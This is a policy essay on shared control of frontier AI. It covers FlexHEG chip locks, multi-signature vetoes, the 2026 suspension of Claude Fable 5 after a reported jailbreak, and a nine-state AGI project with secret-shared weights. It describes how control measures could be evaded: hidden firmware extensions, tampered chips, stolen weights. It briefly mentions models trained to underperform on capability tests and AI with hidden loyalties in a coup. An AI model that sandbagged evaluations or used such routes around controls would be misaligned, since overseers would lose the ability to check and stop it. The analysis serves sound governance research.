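FlexHEG's rules would be part of the guarantee processor's firmware, the basic software that controls it. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest that a small group of "approvers", probably major states or blocs, should have to sign every new version of the firmware. Manufacturers would put the approvers' public keys into each processor during assembly. Smaller states could act together as one approver.

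Each version would expire after a set time, perhaps three months, and a chip without a newer version would then lock. This would force owners to install stricter rules once the approvers had agreed on them. If the approvers could not all agree on a new version, a majority of them could extend the current one.

The majority rule makes the chips much more reliable. Suppose three approvers each have an independent 5% chance of refusing in any quarter. If every renewal needed all three, the chips would lock at some point in 46% of years. If any two could extend the old version, the chips would lock in only 2.9% of years.

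But it also reverses the effect of a veto. Under Buterin's plan, any one of the three bodies can stop the chips by refusing to sign, so the most cautious one decides whether AI continues. Under FlexHEG, an approver that refuses to sign blocks the new rules, and the other two can keep the old ones in force. Aarne and Petrie accept that the approver most willing to take risks would therefore decide how strict the rules became. FlexHEG could work well for limits that everyone had already accepted, but a state that benefited from a gap in them could refuse to close it.

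Aarne and Petrie also consider giving each approver the power to stop AI research by letting the rules expire. Chips that only ran existing models would keep working under a simple "baseline ruleset" that never expired. The difficulty is building chips that can reliably distinguish AI research from running existing models.

Approvers could use extensions to cheat. Suppose all three approvers sign a stricter version, and then two of them secretly extend the old one and load it onto chips in a hidden data centre. Those chips cannot detect that a stricter version exists. Inspectors could require a report from every chip showing which version it is running, but a state might claim that the missing chips were lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie's other remedy is to keep each approver's key inside a device that numbers its signatures and will not sign two conflicting versions. They leave the details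 to further research.

Worse, a state could find a flaw that frees its own chips from the rules, then refuse to sign the repair and remain the only state the rules do not bind. Aarne and Petrie think even the possibility of this might make binding rules unacceptable to major powers.

They conclude that a weaker agreement would probably be more stable. The chips would only produce proof of how their owners had used them, and states would retaliate against anyone who broke the rules or stopped providing proof. A state that cheated would gain less, because its rivals could drop their own restrictions as soon as they found out. The argument is good, but such an agreement would give up shared authorization altogether, since no state would need another's consent before acting.

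### One design, one factory, one update key

However many governments sign, each chip has to check their signatures, and thousands of identical chips will check them the same way. Ansari calls the guarantee processor a single point of failure. A flaw in its design or its clock could cancel every signer's veto at once. For example, a chip whose clock had stopped would treat an old signature as current.

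One alternative spreads the lock across the AI chip in thousands of small security blocks, each controlling an essential part of the circuit. Ansari says 10,000 of them would use less than 1% of the transistors on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. An attacker with a microscope and a fine drill would have far more to disable. But the blocks are copies of one design and hold the same public keys, so a forged signature that opened one would open them all. The blocks would also check elliptic-curve signatures, which the cryptographic discoveries of December 2026 may have made unsafe. Because the keys are fixed permanently in the silicon, owners would have to replace the chips if someone broke the signature method.

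FlexHEG's designers want the processor to be open source, so that every state can examine it. Aarne and Petrie doubt that examination alone would satisfy the most suspicious states, because a clever designer can hide a weakness that reviewers miss. Rival blocs could instead each design and make their own processor to the same specification. All data would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed, which is in effect a 2-of-2 rule for hardware. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this might raise the cost of the security measures from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost.

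Two processors would protect well against a deliberate back door, because if one bloc used a back door in its processor, the other bloc's processor would expose it. They would protect less well against honest mistakes, because people who work separately can still make the same ones, as Knight and Leveson's students often did. The part that compares the two outputs would still need an enclosure that both blocs trusted. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's.

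The factory is harder to duplicate. Only three companies, TSMC, Samsung and Intel, dominate the production of advanced chips. This concentration makes chips a convenient point of control, but it also means that one compromised production line could supply altered processors to every country. Aarne and Petrie therefore propose several layers of defence:

- Representatives of each major bloc would watch production on site.
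- A different organisation from the manufacturer would test every processor.
- Processors would go to testing sites, and finished devices to customers, at random.
- Specialists would examine about one finished device in a thousand in great detail, including its physical structure.

If someone slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, the chance that the specialists would pick at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. With 3,000 altered devices the chance is 95%, but with 100 it is only 9.5%, and with one it is 0.1%. These figures assume that the specialists always recognise an altered device. If they recognised only half of them, the chance of catching a batch of 1,000 would fall to 39%.

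Sampling therefore works best against someone who wants to train a forbidden model, because that would take many altered chips. It does little to stop someone from stealing a model's weights, which may take only one compromised device. Random delivery helps more against theft, because the thief cannot predict which data centre will receive the altered device. To defeat all the layers, an attacker would have to corrupt the production line, the random assignment and a testing site without any bloc's observers noticing. These barriers are largely independent as long as the blocs do not leave all of them to the same staff.

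The key that signs firmware updates could be the weakest point, especially if governments built the system quickly from existing chips. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that new firmware might make present-day chips depend on occasional authorization from the manufacturer or a regulator. Many chips will run any firmware the manufacturer has signed, so if the new firmware checked for the signatures of three governments, the manufacturer could remove that check without asking any of them.

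If an adversary has an independent 5% chance of obtaining each government's signature, it would obtain all three 0.0125% of the time. Adding a 1% chance that it obtains the manufacturer's key raises the total risk to about 1%, which is about 80 times as high.

FlexHEG would close this override path by giving the approvers control over updates. But Petrie and Aarne would also let an update change the rules for accepting later ones. An approver that signs firmware after reading only a summary could therefore give up its own veto, much as Bybit's executives did. Each state would need its own engineers to inspect the code and confirm that the file awaiting signature was built from that code.

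### The power of a veto

Requiring several signatures spreads power, because nobody can start a risky training run alone. But it also gives every signer power over a technology that everyone else wants to use, which is the main objection to the proposal by Sastry and colleagues. They acknowledge the problem and point out that giving many parties a veto has often blocked desirable projects in other fields, including ones that served the goals the vetoes were meant to protect.

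A signer could also withhold its signature to win an unrelated concession. If each signer had a 2% chance of doing this in a given year, it would cause a crisis in about 6% of years with three signers and about 18% with ten.

Buterin answers that a signer cannot aim its veto at anyone, since the chips all run or all stop. This prevents the most obvious abuse, shutting down a rival's data centres while keeping one's own running. However, a shutdown would hurt some states much more than others. A government with few AI chips would lose little by stopping them all, so it could credibly threaten to do so. The signers also could not stop one reckless company's chips without stopping the same kind of chips in every hospital and bank that used them, which would make the signers reluctant to act at all.

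FlexHEG's approvers could agree on rules that discriminate against one country. Aarne and Petrie's example is a rule that slows down a type of chip used mainly by that country. They expect every major state to insist on a veto over new rules for this reason, so they reject simple majority voting. Their other safeguards include the baseline ruleset, which would always permit small computations and might permit models that the approvers had once declared safe. They would also like to prohibit some kinds of future rules, but they doubt that anyone could define "unfair to one state" precisely enough for a processor to check.

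Another arrangement would let a chip run if any one of several major states licensed it. Chips would stop only if all of those states refused, so no single state could use the threat of a shutdown to pressure the others. Wrongful shutdowns would be very rare, but a developer could take a request that should be refused to the most compliant state. This rule suits chips in everyday use, because shutting them down would do immediate harm. Giving each state a veto is easier to justify for the largest training runs, which are rare and can usually wait.

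### What the signers would need to know

Signers need some information about a training run to judge it, but the details may be a company's or a state's most valuable secrets. Sastry and colleagues suggest limiting what signers see and using zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic proofs that a statement is true that reveal nothing else. A company might prove that its run would stay below an agreed computing limit without revealing the exact amount or the design of its model.

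Such proofs take a lot of computation. Ansari cites earlier research that found them too inefficient for large training runs and suggested that the parties check parts of the work on a computer cluster they all trusted. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call that "a tall order". FlexHEG instead gives the guarantee processor access to everything and has it report only the conclusion. This takes much less computation but makes every signer rely on the same processor.

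Even a perfect proof may not tell the signers whether a project is dangerous. The size of a training run is easy to state and check, but it is much harder to establish whether the finished model will be dangerous, partly because a developer can train a model to do badly on tests of its abilities. Petrie and colleagues call this a very difficult open problem. Aarne and Petrie add that misuse often depends on what people do with the results of a computation, which no chip can detect. A signer who received only a proof of size would know more than Bybit's executives did, but might still approve a harmful project that met every technical condition.

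Buterin's plan avoids part of this problem because the signers do not assess individual runs. They decide each week whether AI in general has become too dangerous, and they can do that without seeing any one company's designs. They would still need to learn about alarming behaviour inside a laboratory, perhaps within days, and the laboratory might be the only party that had seen it.

### How close the chips are

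Ansari's survey, published in April 2026, rated 20 ways of governing AI through hardware on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Multi-party control of training runs received the lowest rating, and Ansari reported that no prototype existed. Nobody had settled how to manage the keys, who would choose the signers, what to do if one did not respond, or how much delay the signatures would add.

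Ansari rated FlexHEG and built-in off-switches one step better, as still requiring research and development, a category for plausible ideas without working prototypes. Some of the components already exist. The H100 can check that its firmware is genuine and report this to a remote computer, and Intel has sold processors with features that customers unlock by paying. But nobody designed these functions to withstand a government with a laboratory and unlimited access to the chip. Ansari argues that the lock need not be unbreakable if inspectors can reliably detect that someone has broken it, which is roughly the standard that nuclear inspectors apply. Detection is enough to support retaliation afterwards, but not to enforce a veto, because a state that no longer cared about being caught could break the locks and run its chips.

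Replacing the world's AI chips would also take years. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add FlexHEG to their designs, and that it would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years before the older chips are too slow for leading work. If manufacturers had started when Ansari's survey appeared, the replacement would be complete between the end of 2029 and early 2034. Adding the device to existing chips would be quicker. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one such version in under two years. But a retrofitted device is easier to separate from the chip, and someone would first have to find all the chips.

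Developers could get around any of these schemes by using chips without locks. Aarne and Petrie propose a census of existing AI chips, with inspections to prevent stockpiling, and would probably exempt the graphics chips in home computers. Developers are also learning to train models on scattered machines. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. These models are small compared with the leading ones, but the limit is rising. Buterin expects that a laptop will probably be able to do what today's supercomputers can in about five years, so he regards his weekly signatures as a way to gain time. For now, a government that wants to stop an AI model has to order the company running it to stop it.

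## One government's order: the suspension of Claude Fable 5 and plans to divide national authority

The United States gave such an order on 12 June 2026, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. According to *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026), the US government had never before explicitly limited the release of a leading AI model. Lutnick did not need any other department's formal consent to issue the order.

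### From a phone call to a shutdown

Anthropic had released the two models on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 came with strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Within days, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a jailbreak (a way round Fable 5's safeguards), and Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else, and they sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent.

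According to *Fable 5被封禁前24小时*, 张's Chinese summary of press reports, the National Security Agency assessed Amazon's findings. About half a dozen senior officials then joined three calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He defended the safeguards, asked for more time and information, and never agreed to withdraw the model.

The two sides describe that Friday differently. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official says the administration spent hours trying to persuade the company. A source at Anthropic says the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without further explanation. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI* quotes a White House official who told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after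 begging them for hours". The central disagreement is the same in both accounts. The officials wanted the model withdrawn before they discussed the evidence further, and Amodei wanted the evidence first. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

### The government's reasons and the company's objections

Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, made a fuller case in public. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Sacks said that a credible partner of both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic refused either to fix it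 or to pull the model. Fortune (2026) reports that he also said the administration acted reluctantly and wanted Fable 5 back in general use as soon as possible. In Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), a senior official blames the company's reaction to the warning.

The government could also point to Anthropic's own warnings that models of this class had hacking skills too dangerous for general release. Fable 5 was such a model with safeguards added. Once somebody had found one way past the safeguards, officials had reason to wonder whether there were others, and a hostile intelligence service could have used the weekend to look for them.

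Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that the letter gave no specific details of the danger. The company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Testers from the American and British governments and elsewhere had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic thinks no developer can prevent every narrow jailbreak, so the same standard would stop almost all new models. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved it before its release.

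Anthropic later gave Amazon's test to other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model tested could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic.

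The published evidence about the jailbreak favours Anthropic, although most of it comes from Anthropic. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, but S&P Global (2026) reports no findings from that evaluation. Officials could reasonably have wanted the model off for a few hours while somebody checked, but 18 days of controls are hard to justify on this evidence.

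Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had put the company on a national security blacklist. Sacks denied any connection between that dispute and the June order, and nobody has shown that the order was retaliation. But because one department acted alone, no independent party had to be convinced that it wasn't.

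### The legal basis and the missing review

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Bureau of Industry and Security sends to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. The bureau sends such letters fairly regularly to block chip sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* finds the breadth of this one unprecedented. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the letter. One is section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation about military-intelligence users in particular countries, which Lutnick applied to every foreign person in the world.

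The weakest part of the legal argument is the word "export". A person who uses Fable 5 sends it a question and gets an answer, while the model stays on the company's servers. The bureau advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

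The government has two possible arguments. Rozenshtein suggests that a model's outputs might count as controlled technology if they supply information necessary for a cyber weapon. Or Commerce could argue that a foreign laboratory can question a model millions of times and train a copy on the responses. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives reasons to doubt both. On the first, Lutnick's letter covered the models and did not mention particular outputs. On the second, the rules on releasing software to foreigners inside the United States exempt the machine-readable form of a program, even though an expert can, with much work, recover the original code from it. Rozenshtein still calls the authority plausible.

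No court decided the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. The Export Control Reform Act also gives challengers fewer legal grounds than most laws do. According to the text on govinfo, most decisions under the Act are exempt from the general statute that lets the public comment on new rules and lets courts review agencies' actions. Legion therefore argued that Lutnick had exceeded his powers.

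There was little review inside the government either. Kessler said that no other department had reviewed the letter and that the law did not require them to. Licence applications normally also go to the State, Defense and Energy departments, so restoring access would ordinarily involve four departments, although one could cut it off alone.

On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House wrote to Lutnick (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process set out in the same section of the Act. They also asked who would decide when the models could return, a decision Lutnick ended up making.

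### How access came back

The order was to stay in force until the bureau sent another letter, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. In the first such letter, on 26 June, Lutnick wrote, "I have determined that appropriate safeguards are in place," as quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, and exempted a list of trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models.

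Under the terms reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for present and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (Spencer Fane, 2026) points out that he set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

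Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but flags more harmless programming requests. Anthropic says the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is correct, Lutnick's own experts thought highly of the safeguards whose weakness had prompted his order.

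The suspension order affected other companies too, and using the power to stop a model gave the government something close to a power to license them. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme for testing models before release and expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. But on 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, after telling officials who the partners were. When a congressman asked how the government could get the next laboratory to cooperate, Kessler answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal".

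### Different rules for stopping and releasing

In practice, a leading American model now runs only if its company wants to run it and the Commerce Department doesn't stop it. This is a sensible arrangement for a dangerous model, since either party can prevent harm alone. The problem in June arose after the stop, because the office that had imposed it also decided how long it lasted and faced no deadline.

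A second consent could apply either before a stop begins or only to its continuation. Suppose two offices each judge a model wrongly 10% of the time, independently of each other:

| Rule for a stop | Safe model off on day 1 | Safe model off on day 4 | Dangerous model on, day 1 | Dangerous model on, day 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One office decides | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Both must agree first | 1% | 1% | 19% | 19% |
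| One can stop, the other must confirm within three days | 10% | 1% | 10% | 19% |

Requiring both offices to agree before a stop protects companies best, but it nearly doubles the chance that a dangerous model keeps running. Requiring confirmation within three days of a stop is as fast as letting a single office act, and it prevents most unjustified stops from lasting. However, a reviewer who is too cautious about confirming the stop may let a dangerous model back into use on the fourth day. That risk would be smaller if the reviewer could also require extra monitoring or narrower access, instead of only confirming or ending the stop.

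The right rule also depends on how far the parties can undo a decision. Anthropic could switch Fable 5 back on, but in the meantime network defenders lost a useful tool, and Legion told the court that losing access threatened its business. Releasing a hosted model is partly reversible, because the company can switch it off but can't take back what users have already learned from it. Nobody can undo publishing the weights, so that should need more consents than a hosted release.

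One signature can reasonably be enough to stop a model for everyone for a short time, but exempting chosen users from the stop should require at least two from the start. A government that can stop a model and then exempt whomever it chooses can create exclusive access, the condition that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar regard as most useful to people plotting an AI-enabled coup. From 26 to 30 June, Lutnick's letters let only Anthropic and the organisations on his list give foreign employees access to Mythos 5 without a licence, and the original order never restricted American officials.

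### Who could hold the second key

Giving the second key to the departments that already review licences might have changed very little in June. The White House was closely involved in the decision, the president can dismiss every department's head, and the defense secretary publicly celebrated the order. White House pressure would affect all the departments at once, as pressure from large states could affect all three of Buterin's signing bodies, so the extra departments would add little protection.

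A judge would be more independent. Judges already approve search warrants within hours, and some hear classified applications in secret. In June a judge could have asked for the evidence that Anthropic says it never received. But the American court that hears secret surveillance applications has historically approved nearly all of them, so the main benefit might be that officials would have to write down their case before acting.

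Congress is too slow to be one of the parties that must approve each order. Its members wrote six days after the order, asked for a reply by 26 June, and questioned Kessler only after the controls had ended. Congress is better placed to decide who else must give approval. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, wants Congress to create an AI security review agency with CAISI as the technical core. The agency would normally review a model for 30 days before its release. If there were an acute threat, it could impose a temporary order after a 72-hour emergency review, followed by independent validation and a written decision within 30 days. Orders would lapse if the government missed its deadlines, and companies could go to court.

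Rasser also proposes milder remedies than a shutdown. A narrow jailbreak might require only a repair and monitoring, which would probably have been enough for Fable 5. These remedies matter more than the timetable, under which a temporary order could last 30 days, longer than the June controls did, and a dangerous model might stay in use during the three-day review before the order.

Rasser proposes to keep the agency independent by giving its leaders fixed, staggered terms, funding it from taxes instead of industry fees, publishing unclassified findings and accrediting several competing evaluators. He leaves open who would appoint the leaders. Fixed terms protect them only if the president cannot dismiss them early, and presidents have fought such limits in court. Funding is a smaller obstacle. CAISI has about 30 staff and has received about $30 million since 2024, and Rasser cites an estimate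 that a properly equipped body would cost $84 million a year.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) would have Congress give a board binding powers, and would let either staff or leaders start a pause. Binding powers would make the board a key-holder rather than an adviser, since nobody could lawfully proceed over its refusal. Letting staff start a pause covers the case where engineers see a danger that the board and leaders may not notice in time, and their superiors want to continue.

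Letting any employee start a pause would cause many false alarms, though. If each of 1,000 employees had a 0.1% chance a year of calling an unnecessary pause, work would stop needlessly in 63% of years. Requiring three employees to join would lower that to at most 8%. In a real emergency, three should be easy to find, because many employees would probably see the same alarming evidence. A common cause helps here because it is the danger itself that makes the key-holders act together. The rule would still need to protect employees from dismissal and say who could end the pause, or leaders could restart the work an hour later.

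Outside auditors are a weaker second party, because they report on what a company does and usually cannot prevent it. Under the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, six companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of December, according to Reuters. The companies choose and pay them, as the polluting plants did in Gujarat before the experiment there. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The president does not control the state's authority to require them, but an annual audit could not have affected a crisis that lasted 18 days.

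| Possible second party | Who appoints it | Who pays | Who informs it | Who can dismiss it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another department | President, with the Senate | Congress | Commerce | President |
| CAISI | Commerce Department | Congress | Developers, by agreement | Commerce secretary |
| Rasser's agency | Not settled | Congress | Developers and accredited evaluators | Nobody before the term ends, if courts uphold this |
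| Board with powers from Congress | Depends on the law | Depends on the law | Developers, if the law compels them | Depends on the law |
| Federal judge | President, with the Senate | Congress | The government, and the company if it may attend | Congress, by impeachment |
| Auditor under the accord | The company | The company | The company | The company, unless the contract prevents it |

The parties' information is the hardest thing to make independent. A judge whom nobody can dismiss may still see only the government's account, and a well-funded agency may still depend on the developer for access to the model. If both offices in the earlier example had relied on the same Amazon report, the second would probably have repeated the first one's mistake.

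### When the executive is the threat

In an AI-enabled coup, the plotter might already control many of the officials in the table. Besides spreading access to AI among several parties, Davidson and colleagues want developers to train their systems to refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the instruction. Independent testers would look for hidden loyalties built into a model, and security measures would have to work even against a company's senior executives.

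These safeguards would partly restore the check that human staff provide when they refuse an unlawful order. But whoever trains an AI system in effect appoints it, informs it and can replace it. A leader who could retrain the model, or use a version without the refusals, would not need a second party's approval, so the security measures and the outside testers matter more than the written rule.

The Fable 5 episode shows a weakness in another of their proposals, that governments should buy AI from several independent suppliers. A supplier can check a president by refusing an improper request, but an official who can stop any supplier's models without review can punish the refusal. Anthropic had refused two military uses months before the June order. Even if the order was unrelated to that dispute, other suppliers might reasonably consider both events before refusing a request. A reviewer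 outside the executive branch would make the threat of punishment less credible.

### The case for leaving it to one office

Alexander Hamilton made the classic argument for undivided executive power in *The Federalist* No. 70 in 1788. He argued that one person can act decisively, quickly and secretly, and that the public knows whom to blame. These reasons also apply to AI.

Speed may matter even more than it did in June. One of OpenAI's newer models broke into a simulated company network in just over five hours, so a three-day review would give an attacker time for a dozen such operations. This is a strong argument for letting one office order a stop, but it is much less relevant to how long the stop should last without anyone else's agreement. Lutnick's letter came about a day after Jassy's call, and the government then took 18 days to lift the controls, which was enough time for a reviewer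 to read the evidence.

Secrecy also has a purpose, because a public explanation of a jailbreak teaches people to use it, and the evidence of foreign interest may come from spies. But the government can still show this information to a judge or a board member with a security clearance, and it has to tell the developer enough to repair the fault. The letter stayed secret for only four days before Bloomberg published it.

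The argument from accountability is harder to answer. Voters can remove a president but not a board of experts with fixed terms, and when several bodies must agree, each can blame another for the result. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars would also lobby whichever reviewer seemed most sympathetic. These are good reasons to keep the number of key-holders small and to make each publish its decisions. They are weaker support for the June arrangement, because its officials were hard to hold to account even though the letter carried only one signature. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny the report about Jassy's call and referred questions about the analysis to another part of the department. The detailed commitments remain unpublished. Rasser adds that the system is already open to private influence, since the order began with one chief executive's conversation with a cabinet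 secretary.

Kessler told Congress that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". That may be true of detailed rules written in advance, which could be out of date within months. A rule that set a deadline and required a second reader would not need to specify what makes a model dangerous. It would only require the government, within a few days of acting, to persuade somebody it could not dismiss.

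The order was aimed only at foreigners, and even the most independent American reviewer would give them no say. CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic policy, concludes that allied governments become vulnerable when they build their operations on American AI. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and urged the European Union to secure AI of its own. That would free Europe from an American veto, but it would also create another powerful AI industry that a single authority could control.

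## A proposed AI project with keys divided between nine states

European governments could also seek a share in controlling American AI instead of building a rival to it. The philosopher William MacAskill describes how this might work in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Under his plan, nine states would together build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. They would divide the encrypted weights between them so that no state could unlock a stored copy alone.

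MacAskill wants the project to have at least a short monopoly, so that it can slow down at dangerous moments. He also wants to prevent any single country from controlling superintelligence. The second aim is hard to reconcile with the terms he thinks the United States would accept, which would give it most of the votes and half of the computers.

### The founders and their votes

The founders would be the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries that the chip industry depends on (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to join, though both could buy in later. Members would promise not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ floating-point operations unless the project approved. The project would hire one or more AI companies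 and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt.

The United States would own 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. The plan reserves another 10% for countries in good standing, meaning those that have neither trained a forbidden model nor attacked a member. The remaining 23% would be for sale in stages to other states, companies and individuals. Only states can vote, in proportion to their equity. Ordinary questions need a simple majority, so the United States could decide them alone.

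A stricter rule applies to major decisions, which include when to deploy a model, when to release its weights and what limits to put on the values it learns. The plan's summary requires two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, which means six of the nine, but the draft treaty mentions only the votes.

If companies buy all of the equity on sale, or nobody buys any, that equity carries no votes. Of the 77 votes that remain, the United States holds 52, the other founders 15, and countries in good standing 10. The United States then has 67.5% of the votes, just over two-thirds, and could take every major decision alone under the treaty text. MacAskill evidently did not intend this, because he says the rule for major decisions should meaningfully constrain American power.

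Other countries could end the American supermajority by buying slightly more than one percentage point of the equity. The table shows how many of the eight other founders would then have to vote with the United States to reach a supermajority, assuming the eight hold equal shares and every other country votes against it.

| Equity bought by other countries | Total votes | American share | Other founders needed |
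|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77 | 67.5% | 0 |
| 5% | 82 | 63.4% | 2 |
| 10% | 87 | 59.8% | 4 |
| 23% | 100 | 52.0% | 8 |

However, the draft treaty lets a two-thirds vote exclude a country that wants to join. A United States with 67.5% of the votes could turn away buyers who would reduce its share. It could also amend the treaty or declare that other countries were no longer in good standing. If no other country were in good standing, the United States would hold 52 of 67 votes, or 78%.

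Also requiring six founders to agree, as the summary does, would close this override path, because the United States would always have to persuade five other governments. Two smaller gaps would remain. The draft treaty lists the major decisions but does not specify who decides whether a disputed question belongs on the list. If an ordinary majority decides, the United States could classify almost anything as minor. The list also omits starting a large training run, although a safety policy approved by two-thirds of the votes would govern development in general.

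### Six shares out of nine

If the technology allows it, each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, regardless of its equity, and nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. In a note to the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill suggests using Shamir's secret sharing, which would give a 6-of-9 rule.

This rule is very strong if the founders are independent. If an adversary had a 5% chance of obtaining each founder's share, it would obtain six shares about 0.0001% of the time, for an effective number of 4.6 keys. If each founder were unavailable 5% of the time, the group could not decrypt the weights 0.06% of the time.

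But five of the nine states belong to one intelligence alliance, the Five Eyes, and together they need only one more share. Suppose they always acted together and had a 5% chance of wrongly consenting. There would be an 18.5% chance that at least one of the other four founders also consented, so six shares would come together 0.93% of the time. The effective number would drop from 4.6 to 1.6. The Ronin bridge had nearly the same structure, with one company holding four of the five signatures that a thief needed.

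The other four founders could stop the alliance only if they all refused. Germany and the Netherlands belong to NATO, and Japan and South Korea have defence treaties with the United States, so refusing would not be easy for any of them.

### From a stored copy to a running model

A model cannot run while its weights are encrypted. To make it usable, six founders would have to supply their shares, a computer would reconstruct the key, and the decrypted weights would be loaded into the memory of thousands of chips. The data centre would then hold a complete working copy. If two founders changed their minds the next day, they could refuse to decrypt the stored copy again, but whoever controlled the building would already have the model.

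Training makes this even harder because the weights change with every step, and the chips need the latest values to calculate the next one. Nine governments cannot approve each step, so the newest and most capable model would exist in usable form before anyone divided it. MacAskill wants the division to guard against the United States taking full control of the data centres once it has AGI, but that is when a working copy is most likely to be on American soil.

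Dividing the key is much better suited to models that nobody is running. If the founders trained a model and shelved it as too dangerous, a 6-of-9 rule would prevent any one of them from quietly bringing it back, as long as nobody had kept a working copy. That is hard to verify, because copying a model leaves no trace in the original.

### Running a model without decrypting it

Secure multi-party computation could in principle close the gap. Several computers hold shares of the weights and calculate the model's answers together without any of them seeing the whole. The threshold signatures used for cryptocurrency work in a similar way, but a language model needs billions of operations for every word, far more than the handful needed for a signature.

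Dong, Lu and colleagues tested this in *PUMA* (2023). Three computers jointly ran a model with seven billion parameters and took about five minutes per token (a word or part of a word), so a 500-token answer would have taken nearly two days. In *SIGMA* (2024), Gupta, Jawalkar and colleagues used graphics processors to run a 13-billion-parameter model once in less than a minute. This is much faster, but an ordinary server produces many tokens a second from a model of that size, and the leading models are far bigger. Fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a single computer calculate on encrypted numbers, has generally been slower still.

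Distance adds a delay that faster chips cannot remove. If each token required 1,000 exchanges of messages, and each round trip between continents took a tenth of a second, the computers would spend 100 seconds per token waiting. Training with secure computation is not feasible at present. If it made a three-month training run a thousand times slower, the run would take 250 years.

A cheaper method is to divide the model itself. Language models process text through many layers in sequence, so each state could keep some of the layers in its own data centre and pass its results to the next. With nine states in the chain and a delay of a tenth of a second between neighbours, each token would take about a second, which is slow but usable for some purposes. This is a 9-of-9 rule, so any state could stop the model by withdrawing, but a single broken cable would also stop it for everyone. A state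 with half of the layers might also be able to train replacements for the rest, at much less than the cost of a new model.

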